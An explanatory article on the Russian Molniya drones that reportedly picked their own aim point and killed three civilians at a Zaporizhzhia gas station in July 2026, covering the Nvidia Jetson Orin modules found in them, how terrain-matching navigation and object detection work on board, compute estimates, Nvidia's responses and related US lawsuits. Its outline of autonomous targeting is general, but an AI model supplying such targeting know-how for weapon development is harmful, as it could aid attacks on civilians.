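# Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the Russian autonomous drones used against Zaporizhzhia

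## The strike of 6 July 2026 and what was found in the drones

On 6 July 2026, a Russian attack drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine near the front line, and killed three civilians. On 24 August, The New York Times reported that the drone's software had picked its final target and that no person had confirmed the choice. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia mass-produces. Ukrainian investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in Molniya drones sent against the city. These small computers run trained neural networks inside a machine, and Nvidia, a US company, sells them mainly for robots and cameras. The United States restricts exports to Russia for military use, so the discovery also raised the question of how Russia obtained them.

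Until 2026, the only large-scale use of machine vision by either army was terminal guidance, in which software steers a drone over the last stretch of flight to a target that a person has chosen. In autonomous target selection, the software picks the target and no person confirms the choice. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The New York Times that the Zaporizhzhia strike was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians under fully autonomous targeting. Ruberry (2026) wrote more broadly in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's wording is safer, because a drone of this kind could have killed earlier without anyone recovering the evidence.

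### The strike

Ivan Fedorov, head of the Zaporizhzhia regional military administration, warned residents about drones and reported explosions within twenty minutes. By about ten o'clock, according to 24 Канал's *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* (2026), he had added that Russian forces had been attacking gas stations in the city since the morning and that one strike had injured three people. It is unclear whether this was the fatal strike.

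Details of the flight became public only with the August report, which several outlets summarised. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), about six drones flew together without transmitting radio signals. They were part of a larger assault in which Russia launched waves of drones at the city. Operators had programmed one drone in the group to fly to a particular gas station. As it approached, its onboard software picked an aim point within the station, probably the propane tanks.

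The drone never reached its target. People had chosen the gas station, and software reportedly chose the object within it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering below. The three people killed were near the wall and had not been the target.

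Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* names the three people killed: Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Bubynets was in her second year of accounting and taxation at Zaporizhzhia National University. According to the university's tribute, she worked while studying and also danced. Лютіков (2026) reproduced the tribute in *У неї було багато планів* the day after her death.

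Officials' first figures differ a little from these. *Ruscists attack Zaporizhzhia with UAV*, from the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, reports that on the evening of the strike Fedorov counted two dead, a woman of 18 and a man of 41, and nine injured. In *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026), the emergency service lists the injured as five women, three men and a boy of eight, with five of them in hospital. Karpiy was not among the dead listed that evening. He was most likely one of the three injured men and died later. Fedorov also wrote that the drone had struck the grounds of the gas station and damaged cars there, but the August accounts say it hit the wall of a nearby building. Both versions could be true if the building stands at the edge of the forecourt, but the later one is based on a closer examination. Russia had not publicly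 acknowledged the incident when Gizmodo wrote about it in August.

### The Molniya

The Molniya, whose name means "lightning", is a small aeroplane made of plywood and simple parts. Russian crews launch it from a catapult or a raised position. In the ordinary version, a pilot wearing goggles watches video from a camera in the nose and steers the aircraft into the target over a radio link. Militarnyi's *Lightning 13* puts the price of the Molniya-2 at up to $1,600 and dates the first combat use to 12 November 2024, when one hit a high-rise building in Kharkiv. A second attack there the next day damaged more than ten vehicles and wounded four civilians. During 2025 Russia began using the Molniya in the Sumy, Zaporizhzhia, Kherson and Donetsk regions as well.

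RBC-Ukraine's *Cheaper, faster* (2026) reported in April that Russian forces were cutting back on expensive strike drones and flying Molniyas instead, citing Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who advises Ukraine's defence minister. Crews sometimes load a Molniya with an anti-tank mine or use it to carry smaller drones towards the front. The aircraft flies low, and its materials reflect little radar. Its declared range is 40 kilometres, but Beskrestnov puts it at 50 or 60. He has also said that 30,000 are shot down every month on all fronts, while Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) counts up to ten launches a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction. These figures are hard to reconcile unless Zaporizhzhia receives only a tiny share, so the larger one deserves some caution.

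The ordinary Molniya's weak point is its radio link. Ukrainian detectors pick up the transmissions and give warning, and jammers drown out the pilot's commands. Jamming is cheap, which matters a great deal against a cheap weapon. A version without the link has no transmissions to detect or jam, so Ukraine has to shoot it down. The extra cost to Russia is modest. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* puts the price of a Jetson Orin module at $249, which would add about a sixth to the price of a $1,600 drone, not counting the other electronics or any reseller's mark-up.

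### The campaign against gas stations

The station in Zaporizhzhia was one of many that Russia attacked. The Center for Information Resilience, a nonprofit that investigates war crimes, recorded 66 Russian attacks on Ukrainian gas stations in June 2026, up from 15 in May, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026). The French researcher Clément Molin had by then mapped 160 stations hit over recent months, 15 of them in Zaporizhzhia region. The defence expert Viktor Kevliuk told the newspaper that the campaign is aimed mainly at civilians and at fuel supplies near the front, where Ukrainian troops also rely heavily on commercial stations. Serhii Kuiun, who runs a fuel market consultancy, thought the attacks were also meant as propaganda, in response to Ukraine's strikes on the Russian oil industry. (Russian media reported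 Ukrainian strikes on 19 stations in Belgorod region over five days in late July.) Station owners have responded by removing their liquefied gas tanks, which the drones' software could reportedly recognise, or by casing them in concrete. The locations of commercial gas stations have been public for years, which probably makes them convenient targets for drones whose routes have to be prepared before launch. Attacks on stations in Zaporizhzhia continued after 6 July. A drone killed one person at another station in the city three days later, as Censor.NET reported in *Occupiers attacked gas station in Zaporizhzhia*, and ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine’s Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026) mentions three more people injured at a station in Zaporizhzhia on 3 August. The reports do not say whether either drone was autonomous.

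### How the autonomous version became known

Ukrainian officials say the first tests of autonomous Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia took place in May 2026. Beskrestnov later said that Russian troops were already using the V2U, an AI-driven drone with similar equipment, against gas stations in Kharkiv that month (Gwara Media, 2026).

The public first heard of the new Molniya from Beskrestnov. He described one that had attacked a Ukrainian facility and carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna, and he thought that navigation, target search and attack might soon become fully autonomous. On 3 July, three days before the deaths at the gas station, he posted a picture of what he now called the autonomous version. He wrote that Russia had begun using it en masse in Zaporizhzhia and warned that a drone detector no longer protected anyone (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous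 AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). Ukraine had also recovered wreckage with a camera, a small computer and no antenna before the 6 July strike, so its air defence already knew the basic design.

In statements the press carried on the day of the strike, however, officials spoke only of a drone and did not mention autonomy. In a radio interview on 7 July, summarised in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov said that Russia was attacking Zaporizhzhia and the Dnipro hydroelectric station with Molniyas that had no antennas, control channels or satellite navigation, and that these drones could find and attack a target. He did not link them to the three deaths.

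Two days later Fedorov announced that police, the National Guard and interceptor crews had shot down an autonomous Molniya over Zaporizhzhia. Euromaidan Press described this as the first confirmed interception of this version. Beskrestnov noted that the aircraft had a separate detonation circuit, set to go off when someone opened the top cover, so that nobody could examine the inside. According to preliminary Ukrainian assessments, the main operator was the 50th Varyag brigade of Russia's unmanned forces, alongside Rubicon, a unit that Russia also uses to test new drones.

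The report of 24 August linked the drones without antennas to a particular strike with named victims, and added what the investigators said they had read from the computers. It described the flights as tests of an experimental system, which is more cautious than Beskrestnov's "en masse". The two descriptions may differ partly in emphasis, because an army can test a weapon by launching it in waves. But the claim of mass use in early July comes from one adviser, who was trying to warn people, and the later accounts do not give a number of autonomous Molniyas that would support it.

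### What the investigators found

Ukrainian drone experts, military officers and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. Some of the autonomous drones had exploded, but others had failed to detonate and were largely intact, which gave the investigators more to examine than a blast site usually does.

- The drones had no antenna through which an operator could have controlled them.
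- They carried a video camera.
- They contained a Jetson Orin, and the circuit board that carried the Nvidia chip bore the stamp "Made in China".
- The computer's storage was unencrypted. In it the investigators found images of the terrain, which the drone could use to hold its course, and code that, by their account, listed the kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* mentions propane tanks among them.

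According to ZN.UA's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*, the Nvidia modules and the lack of antennas first led air defence commanders to suppose that the weapons were autonomous, and the later investigation confirmed it. The main support for this conclusion is the contents of the drone's storage. By August, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defence, had told The New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike."

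It is a little odd that the storage was readable. If the drone shot down in July was typical, the builders rigged the aircraft to explode when opened but did not take the much easier step of encrypting the data. They may have been in a hurry, or confident that the explosive would protect the data, but there is no evidence for either explanation.

Ukraine's domestic security service, the SBU, showed reporters only two guidance systems with damaged but recognisable Jetson parts, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026). The reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy does not appear in the article.

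The summaries also differ on where the modules came from. The Insider describes Jetson Orins in the wreckage of other Russian drones, while Tom's Hardware describes modules from this attack and from intact test drones. Both accounts can be true, because about six drones flew in the group and a module "from this attack" may have come from one that failed to explode. Ukrainian air defence officials say the fatal drone itself carried a Jetson Orin, but the published photographs do not show this.

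Nvidia supplies the Jetson Orin as a module, a small card that holds the processor and memory. The module plugs into a carrier board, often made by another firm, that provides power and connectors for a camera and other devices. Together they form an edge computer, which processes data inside the device without a link to a data centre, so it can keep working in an aircraft that has no radio.

The stamped board was most likely the carrier board, though Gizmodo's description would also fit the module's own card. A Chinese carrier board would not be new in a Russian drone, since TechSpot reports that a V2U contained a Jetson Orin on a board from the Chinese firm Leetop. The stamp shows which country the board was made in, but not who sold the Nvidia module or in which country the two were fitted together.

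## What the Jetson Orin is and what it did in the drone

### The Orin family

Nvidia sells the Jetson Orin as seven different modules. Each combines a general-purpose processor (CPU), which runs the operating system and ordinary programs, with a graphics processor (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once. Neural networks consist mostly of these calculations, so they run much faster on the GPU. According to Nvidia, all seven have the same architecture. They differ mainly in number of processor cores, memory and power consumption. The Nano and NX modules measure about 70 by 45 millimetres, which is smaller than a bank card, and the AGX modules measure 100 by 87 millimetres.

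The table combines Nvidia's specifications with list prices for orders of at least 1,000 modules, taken from Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. The TOPS column gives Nvidia's advertised figures.

| Module | CPU cores | GPU cores | Memory | Power | TOPS | Price before July 2026 | Price since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano 4GB | 6 | 512 | 4 GB | 7–25 W | 34 | $199 | $349 |
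| Orin Nano 8GB | 6 | 1,024 | 8 GB | 7–25 W | 67 | $299 | $399 |
| Orin NX 8GB | 6 | 1,024 | 8 GB | 10–40 W | 117 | $399 | $649 |
| Orin NX 16GB | 8 | 1,024 | 16 GB | 10–40 W | 157 | $599 | $999 |
| AGX Orin 32GB | 8 | 1,792 | 32 GB | 15–60 W | 241 | $899 | $1,799 |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 12 | 2,048 | 64 GB | 15–60 W | 275 | $1,599 | $2,999 |
| AGX Orin Industrial | 12 | 2,048 | 64 GB | 15–75 W | 248 | $2,149 | $3,199 |

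Nvidia did not explain the price increase in July, and industry observers suspect the rising cost of memory. iHLS gave the price of a module as $249, which matches the old price of a developer kit, a module mounted on a carrier board for testing software. At the old list prices, a module would have added between an eighth (Nano 4GB) and three-eighths (NX 16GB) to the cost of a $1,600 Molniya. At the new prices, it would add between about a fifth and more than three-fifths, and Russian buyers presumably pay resellers more than list price.

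No published account names the version in the Molniyas. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (24 November 2026) gives only the family name. Meduza puts the cost at a few hundred dollars, which fits the Nano and NX at the old prices and would be low for an AGX, but the figure may only describe the cheaper end of the family. More is known about the module in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. It was marked TE980M-A1, which Leong (2026) matched to the Orin NX 16GB in *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*.

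Nvidia's *Jetson FAQ* says that modules ship without software and that the buyer loads a software image. Whoever built the guidance system therefore supplied the neural network and the list of targets. Nvidia offers pretrained object-detection networks that developers can adapt with their own pictures, but nothing published shows whether the Molniya's software began as one of these. The FAQ also lists China or the United States as the country of origin for every Orin module except the AGX Industrial. The "Made in China" stamp in the wreckage would therefore be as ordinary on the module itself as on a carrier board.

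Civilian drones use the same hardware. Nvidia (2026) says that Wing, a delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the Orin Nano Super in its fleet. In the same announcement, dated 25 August, Nvidia introduced a successor, the Orin Nano 2, which it expects to sell from the first half of 2027.

### What a TOPS figure counts

A neural network processes an image by multiplying numbers and adding the products, billions of times. TOPS counts each multiplication and each addition as one operation. Nvidia's figures for the Orin assume eight-bit whole numbers, a low-precision format that many networks can use with little loss of accuracy. They are also peak figures, which a program would reach only if it used every circuit all the time.

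The Orin Nano 8GB shows where such a figure comes from. Its GPU has 32 tensor cores, which are circuits built for this kind of arithmetic, and they run at up to 1.02 billion cycles per second. Each core can do 512 multiplications and 512 additions per cycle, or 1,024 operations:

32 × 1.02 billion × 1,024 ≈ 33 trillion operations per second

Nvidia nevertheless advertises the module at 67 TOPS. The doubling comes from sparsity. A network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, and developers can often set many of them to zero with little loss of accuracy. If two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the Orin's GPU can skip the multiplications by zero and finish in about half the time. The advertised figure counts the skipped operations as if the hardware had performed them. Networks that haven't been prepared this way gain nothing, so the "dense" figures apply to them.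 Nvidia gives these as 17 TOPS for the Nano 4GB, 33 for the Nano 8GB and 78 for the NX 16GB. For the AGX Orin 64GB, JetsonHacks (2022) lists 138 dense TOPS next to the advertised 275.

About half of the NX 16GB's total TOPS comes from separate accelerators, which the Nano modules lack. Older articles give lower ratings for the same hardware. Nvidia rated the Nano 8GB at 40 TOPS until a software update let its GPU run faster and raised the power limit from 15 to 25 watts.

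### From the programmed route to the target

According to the published reconstruction, the last human decision was programming the drone's route to the gas station before launch. After that, nobody could redirect the drone or call it back.

The drone then had to keep to its route without satellite navigation, which jammers can also disrupt. Zaporizhzhia lies about 14 kilometres from the front, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). An autopilot can estimate its position from speed, heading and time, but wind pushes a light plywood aircraft sideways and the errors add up. Visual navigation corrects these errors by comparing the camera's view of the ground with stored images of the terrain and taking the best match as the drone's position. The V2U navigated this way under satellite jamming. Russian experts describe the autopilot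 of another drone, the Tyuvik, in much the same terms, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Investigators found terrain images in the Molniya's storage, which is the evidence that it used this method too. The method needs a clear view of distinctive ground, so fog or fresh snow can make it fail.

Near the gas station, the drone's task changed from following a route to finding an object. This requires an object detector, a network trained on pictures with the objects already labeled. According to ZN.UA, such systems learn categories like "river", "military truck" or "person" from thousands of images. A program adjusts the network's weights until its results match the labels. When the network receives a new picture, it returns a list of boxes, each with a category and a score for how well the contents fit. Vadym Kushnikov of the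 Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the Molniya to The New York Times as a preprogrammed tool that had learned in simulation to hunt particular objects. This suggests that at least some of the training pictures were computer-generated.

Local air defence officials said that the tests had focused on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. A propane tank has a characteristic shape, but a recruitment office looks much like any other office building. A drone sent to attack one may have relied on pictures of that building or only on its location, but the published accounts do not specify which.

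They also say little about how the developers improve the network. Beskrestnov believes that Russia uses the V2U to train it, and Colonel Minaiev said that the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes to correct them. The V2U is more convenient for this because it could send pictures back over its two-way mobile data link. A Molniya without an antenna cannot send pictures, so its developers would have to judge a flight from other drones' footage or from what Ukrainians publish about the damage.

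In the last step, the software picked one of the detected objects, probably a propane tank, and steered towards it. Nobody has published how the software chose among several tanks, how high a score it required, or what the drone would have done if it had found no tank. These details matter because a drone that attacks the best match in view, however poor, is much more dangerous to bystanders than one that needs a near-certain match and otherwise flies into an empty field.

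### One image in numbers

YOLOv8 is an openly available object detector that people use for such things as counting cars and checking products on assembly lines. Its publisher, the company Ultralytics, puts the small version at 28.6 billion operations for an image of 640 by 640 pixels. At 30 images per second, an ordinary rate for video, the detector needs

28.6 billion × 30 ≈ 0.86 trillion operations per second.

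This is 2.6% of the Orin Nano 8GB's dense 33 TOPS, or 5% of the Nano 4GB's 17.

Real programs fall well short of the peak, however, because the circuits spend much of their time waiting for data. In Nvidia's own tests, the Nano 8GB processed 158 images per second with ViT-Base, a common network for classifying images. ViT-Base takes about 35 billion operations per image, so the module performed 5.5 trillion operations per second. The test used 16-bit numbers, for which the GPU's peak is 17 trillion, so the module reached about a third of its peak. If YOLOv8 ran equally well in the same format, processing 30 images per second would take 0.86 trillion operations per second, or about 16% of what the module can do in practice. *NVIDIA JetPack 6.2 for Superior AI Performance*, by the camera maker e-con Systems, shows YOLOv8 detecting objects in real time on an Orin Nano.

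Larger detectors run more slowly. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description, processed only 6.2 images per second on the Nano 8GB and 7.2 on the NX 16GB. A drone that has to recognise a few fixed categories does not need that flexibility.

The network in the Molniya is not public, so the calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that one of the smaller Orins would have been enough to detect objects, with capacity left over for visual navigation. An autopilot that only flies to fixed coordinates needs far less computing, so DroneXL argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson. This makes it likely that the builders wanted to process images on board. But terminal guidance also requires onboard image processing, so the module's presence alone does not show that software chose the target.

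### Terminal guidance and jamming

Molniyas with machine vision were flying well before the attacks on Zaporizhzhia. In October 2025 Beskrestnov described intercepted video in which a Molniya locked on to its target automatically. He said on his channel that the main purpose was to hit distant targets when the radio link fails near the ground, as quoted by Kohanets in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*. Hills, trees and buildings block the signal once a drone descends, so a pilot can lose control in the last seconds of an attack.

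Once the pilot has selected a target on the screen, the software follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. It does not need to classify the target, so it could follow a bush as well as a truck. StateWatch's *"Molniya" with AI* (2025) called the equipment of that time a video tracker marketed as artificial intelligence, which seems fair. Selecting targets autonomously requires software that can identify what is in the picture.

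The same computer can run terminal guidance or select targets itself. DroneXL reports that Russia flew some V2Us with terminal guidance only and tested others that selected their own targets. The two uses differ in their software and in when a human makes the last decision. A pilot using terminal guidance decides while looking at the target, seconds before impact. The people who launched the Molniya on 6 July decided before take-off, when they could not know who would be at the gas station.

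Jamming also affects the two methods differently. If a jammer cuts the link before the pilot has selected a target, terminal guidance can't help and the attack will probably fail. Once the software has locked on, it is too late for jamming to stop the attack. Jamming a pilot's commands would make no difference at any stage of the autonomous Molniya's flight. Jamming satellite signals does not help either if the drone navigates by its camera.

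A pilot can also avoid radio jamming by sending commands through an optical fibre, which Kohanets says one Molniya used. But the drone has to unwind the fibre behind it, which limits its range and manoeuvres, and every aircraft still needs a pilot. Autonomous drones need neither the fibre nor a pilot for each aircraft, which probably makes them attractive for launches in waves.

### People near the target

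An object detector identifies whether an image contains something like a propane tank, and where. The result doesn't show whether the station is open, whether someone is filling a car beside the tank, or whether the attack is lawful. ZN.UA reports a claim that self-guided drones find objects more accurately than human pilots can. Even if that is true, greater accuracy only means that the drone hits the right tank more often, regardless of who is standing next to it.

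Developers could also train the network to recognise people, but this would only add more boxes to the list. Someone would still have to write a rule that made the drone turn away when people appeared near the target. The published descriptions of the Molniya's code mention only the categories it was to attack, not such a rule, and the builders of a weapon meant for gas stations are unlikely to have included one.

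The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that, in its failed approach of 6 July, the drone did not get round a building near the station. To reach a tank it has located in the camera image, a drone also needs software that can work out how far away obstacles are and whether the aircraft can turn in time. The Molniya either lacked this ability or used it badly, and it killed people who were not part of the software's task.

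A pilot might have seen them and turned away, or might have hit the same building. A hit on the propane tanks could well have killed others, since the gas station was in a city. The people who programmed the route accepted that danger before the software processed any images of the station.

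## What Nvidia says and what its critics answer

The Russians who built, programmed and launched the drone are primarily responsible for the three deaths. Nobody has shown that Nvidia sold them the computer, and Nvidia did not write the targeting software. Critics argue that Nvidia still owes something to the people Russia attacks with Nvidia products, because the company had known for at least a year that some of its products were ending up in weapons. Nvidia has given much the same answer each time reporters asked.

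### Nvidia's statements

HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, publishes the foreign parts it finds in Russian weapons on a website called War and Sanctions. In June 2025 it added an Orin Nano developer kit from a Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, in the record *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia said at about that time that if a Jetson distributor broke export controls, the company would "cut off their supply".

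On 12 August 2026 HUR announced that it had found an Orin in the S-71M cruise missile. In a reply that Leong reproduced, Nvidia described the modules as consumer-grade and unavailable in Russia. "Pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels," the company added, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. Nvidia said it could not track products after selling them, but would take "appropriate action" against any customer it found violating US export controls.

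The New York Times published its report on the drones twelve days later. According to BlackSeaNews's *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* (2026), Nvidia gave nearly the same answer as before. It said that it sold the Orin to students, developers and startups, had not meant it for military use and could not control the second-hand market. This time it also confirmed that the modules the reporters had photographed were Jetson Orins.

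Nvidia's latest statement dates from 25 November, when the fact-checking site Snopes was examining a picture of an Nvidia module that had spread on social media. People were sharing it as a part of the drone that killed the three civilians, but HUR had published it as a part of the missile. A spokesperson again called the Orin modules "consumer-grade products" and said, "They are not available in Russia and are not designed for military purposes." The rest of the reply, which appears in El-Balad.com's *Anne Applebaum* (2026), also matches the August wording.

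Nvidia's threat has become vaguer since 2025, changing from cutting off a distributor to "appropriate action", which could mean anything from a warning letter upwards. Nvidia did not say in any of these replies, as the press reported them, whether it had tried to find out who first bought the modules.

There is still considerable evidence in Nvidia's favor. The company closed its Russian offices and ended direct sales there in 2022, a year before it released the Orin NX 16GB, the version in the missile, so that module can't be left over from its old Russian business. Somebody else brought it to Russia, probably after hiding its destination from at least one seller.

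Nvidia products also make up a tiny share of the components Ukraine has recorded. In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, the lawyer Mitch Jackson (2026), a critic of the company, counted nine Nvidia entries among the 6,377 component records in HUR's database as of 13 November, or about 0.14%. He warns that these are records and not a count of weapons, so the figure is weak evidence of how many modules Russia has. But it suggests that Nvidia is a minor source of parts compared with the makers of ordinary chips.

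Civilian demand is large. When NVIDIA (2026) announced the Orin Nano 2 in August, it said more than three million developers had built on its robotics products. Almost all of them presumably have nothing to do with the war, but they would be the people most affected by a rule strict enough to keep every module out of Russia.

The term "consumer-grade" is only partly accurate. It fits the developer kit in the Shahed, which a hobbyist can order. But Nvidia also quotes prices for orders of a thousand modules or more and makes an industrial version of the AGX Orin. In its August announcement, published the day after the New York Times report, Nvidia offers the new model for "delivery and inspection drones" and lists the machine-vision company Cognex and the equipment maker Doosan Bobcat among its early users. Nvidia has every right to supply civilian drone makers, but it should expect the computer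 to work well in military drones too.

The suggestion that Russia uses pre-owned modules is plausible for some weapons but less so for the missile. Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* reports that HUR dates the missile's module to March 2025, 17 months before the agency announced the find. In that time, a first owner would have had to buy and resell the module, a trader to get it to Russia, and engineers to build it into a missile that Russia then fired. This could have happened, but a new module from a distributor's or reseller's stock fits the dates more easily. Nobody has published a date for the modules in the Molniyas, so they may well have been second-hand.

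### Anne Applebaum on chips sold to China

Anne Applebaum, a historian who writes for The Atlantic, calls Nvidia's statement a disclaimer in *What Happens to the Microchips Sold to China?* (Applebaum, 2026), published on 25 November. She thinks the origin of the modules is easy to guess because the circuit boards were stamped "Made in China". She expects more advanced Nvidia chips, which the Trump administration has allowed the company to sell to China, to eventually reach the Ukrainian front by the same route. She adds that some Chinese companies are reportedly already offering restricted chips to Russian customers.

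Applebaum directs much of her criticism at the US government. Nvidia lobbied for exemptions from the Biden administration's export controls, and President Trump granted what she regards as favours. In November 2026, she writes, Trump and the vice-president also lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. She argues that the United States should expect anything China acquires to become available to Russia, Iran, North Korea and their partners.

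The stamp is weak evidence for this route, since Orin hardware can come from China no matter where Nvidia sells it. A US government buyer in the forum thread *Jetson AGX Orin 64GB Developer Kit Country of Origin (COO)* found China listed as the origin of an AGX Orin kit. Applebaum may still be right about China, but trade records and the Chinese companies that HUR has linked to the V2U drone are better evidence for her claim than the stamp.

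A leak of Jetsons also does not show how easily the more advanced chips she is worried about would leak. Anyone can buy a Jetson for a few hundred dollars, while those chips go into data centres, cost far more and have fewer buyers. They would not fit in a Molniya either. The more realistic danger is that Russia would use them to train the neural networks its drones carry, which it could do in a data centre far from the front, or even in China.

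### The Dallas lawsuits

A US court is considering whether a chip company can owe damages when its products end up in Russian weapons, though not in a case against Nvidia. On 10 December 2025, Ukrainian civilians filed five lawsuits in state court in Dallas against three chipmakers, Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD, and against Mouser Electronics, which distributes electronic parts and belongs to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company.

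Each suit concerns a different strike. Reform Austin's *U.S. Technology in Russian Missiles?* reports that the lawyers represent about 20 plaintiffs, including the families of 14 people who died, and seek more than $1 million in each case. The victims include children as young as three. One 106-page complaint deals with an attack on a children's hospital, according to Curriden's *Lawsuits* (2025). The weapons in the five cases include the Shahed-136 drone, the Kh-101 cruise missile and the Iskander-M ballistic missile.

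Mikal Watts, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, spent nine days in Ukraine collecting evidence. According to KERA News (2025), he said each drone contains something like a black box that survives the impact, and that the names of Dallas companies can be read on the chips inside.

The suits allege negligence, so the plaintiffs have to show that the four companies owed a duty of reasonable care, failed in it and thereby caused the harm. They argue that the companies sold to third parties that they knew or should have known were supplying Russia. Nobody accuses the companies of selling to the Russian military themselves. Texas law requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. According to Desmarais in *US chip companies are being sued for allegedly powering Russian drones*, the plaintiffs think the companies should have looked more closely at high-risk customers and stopped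 dealing with distributors after public reports had linked them to sanctioned buyers.

The plaintiffs say the companies had been warned, and cite a 2023 study by the Kyiv School of Economics and the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions. It identified 174 foreign components in Russian military drones and attributed 36 of them to Texas Instruments and to Xilinx, a chipmaker that AMD owns. The plaintiffs also say that the companies ignored pressure from their own shareholders. Watts told reporters that an intermediary placing a bulk order online only had to tick a box to confirm that the goods would not go to a sanctioned country (EMSNow, *Ukrainians sue US chip firms for powering Russian drones, missiles*).

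The complaints call this "domestic corporate negligence" (Kohanets, *Major US Chipmakers Face Dallas Lawsuit for Allegedly Powering Russian Missile Attacks*). The phrase is presumably meant to place the wrong in the United States, where the companies decided how to sell, rather than in Ukraine, where the missiles landed. Watts has gone further in public, saying that the companies know their technology is reaching Russia (Kyiv Post, *‘Willful Ignorance’*). They probably do know this in general, since so many people have told them. The plaintiffs would find it much harder to prove that a company knew a particular buyer was sending chips to Russia, but for negligence they only need to show that it should have known.

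Intel responded that it does not do business in Russia, that it stopped shipments to Russia and Belarus after the invasion, and that it holds its distributors to the same legal standards as itself. Mouser said it would answer in court.

In February 2026 the defendants moved the cases to federal court, a step that Curriden (2026), in *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*, thought they might regret. They then asked the federal judge, Sidney Fitzwater, to dismiss the suits, and Curriden (2026), in *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed*, reported that a hearing was set for 19 May. One dispute at the hearing was whether the plaintiffs had sued in time. Dustin Dow, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, argued that people "living under an actual bombardment" could not be expected to meet the usual deadline, and that Texas courts have long suspended such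 deadlines in wartime. Fitzwater said he would rule in the coming weeks (Curriden, 2026).

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would give the plaintiffs a remedy. So as of the May hearing, no court had decided whether the companies owed the victims a duty of care or tested the evidence from the wreckage.

Nvidia is not a defendant in these cases, and press accounts of the Zaporizhzhia strike do not mention a suit against it over the deaths there. Such a suit would be easier in some respects, because a Jetson is a complete computer with its maker's markings, so it is simpler to identify than a small chip on a crowded board, and the families would have plenty of time to file. But no published photograph shows the module from the fatal drone, and no one has identified its seller. A Texas judge's ruling also would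 not bind courts in California, where Nvidia has its headquarters.

### What Nvidia could foresee

HUR reported an Orin in the V2U on 9 June 2025, almost thirteen months before the strike on Zaporizhzhia. Nvidia's comment about cutting off distributors shows that it knew of such finds by that summer. The company would therefore find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen an Orin in a Russian drone in July 2026.

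A court would probably want to know what Nvidia could foresee when it sold the module. The missile's module dates from March 2025, three months before HUR published the V2U find. If Nvidia shipped it to a distributor straight away, the reports about the Orin came too late to serve as a warning, and its critics would have to rely on older ones. Jackson mentions customs records, published by Reuters in July 2024, that showed shipments to Russia of the Jetson TX2, an earlier model that Ukraine had already found in drones. This is a reasonable basis for saying that Nvidia should have been watching the whole Jetson line by early 2025. The argument can't go as far for the Molniyas, because it isn't known when Nvidia made or sold their modules.

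Another disagreement is over what a company must do once it has been warned. Any firm that sells a useful product in large numbers can foresee that somebody will misuse it. If Nvidia knows only that some of its modules will reach Russia, it has no particular sale to refuse and could prevent the harm only by leaving the market. The plaintiffs in Dallas avoid this problem by arguing that the warnings named particular distributors.

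A version of that argument can be made against Nvidia. When HUR published its findings on the V2U, it gave details of two Russian and two Chinese companies that it said had helped supply and assemble the drone's components. Jackson rightly calls such a listing a lead, which still has to be proved in court. But a company can follow up a lead without waiting for a conviction. Nvidia could have asked its distributors whether they had sold to either of the Chinese companies, and stopped sales while it investigated. It may have done so, and if it did, saying so would help its case considerably.

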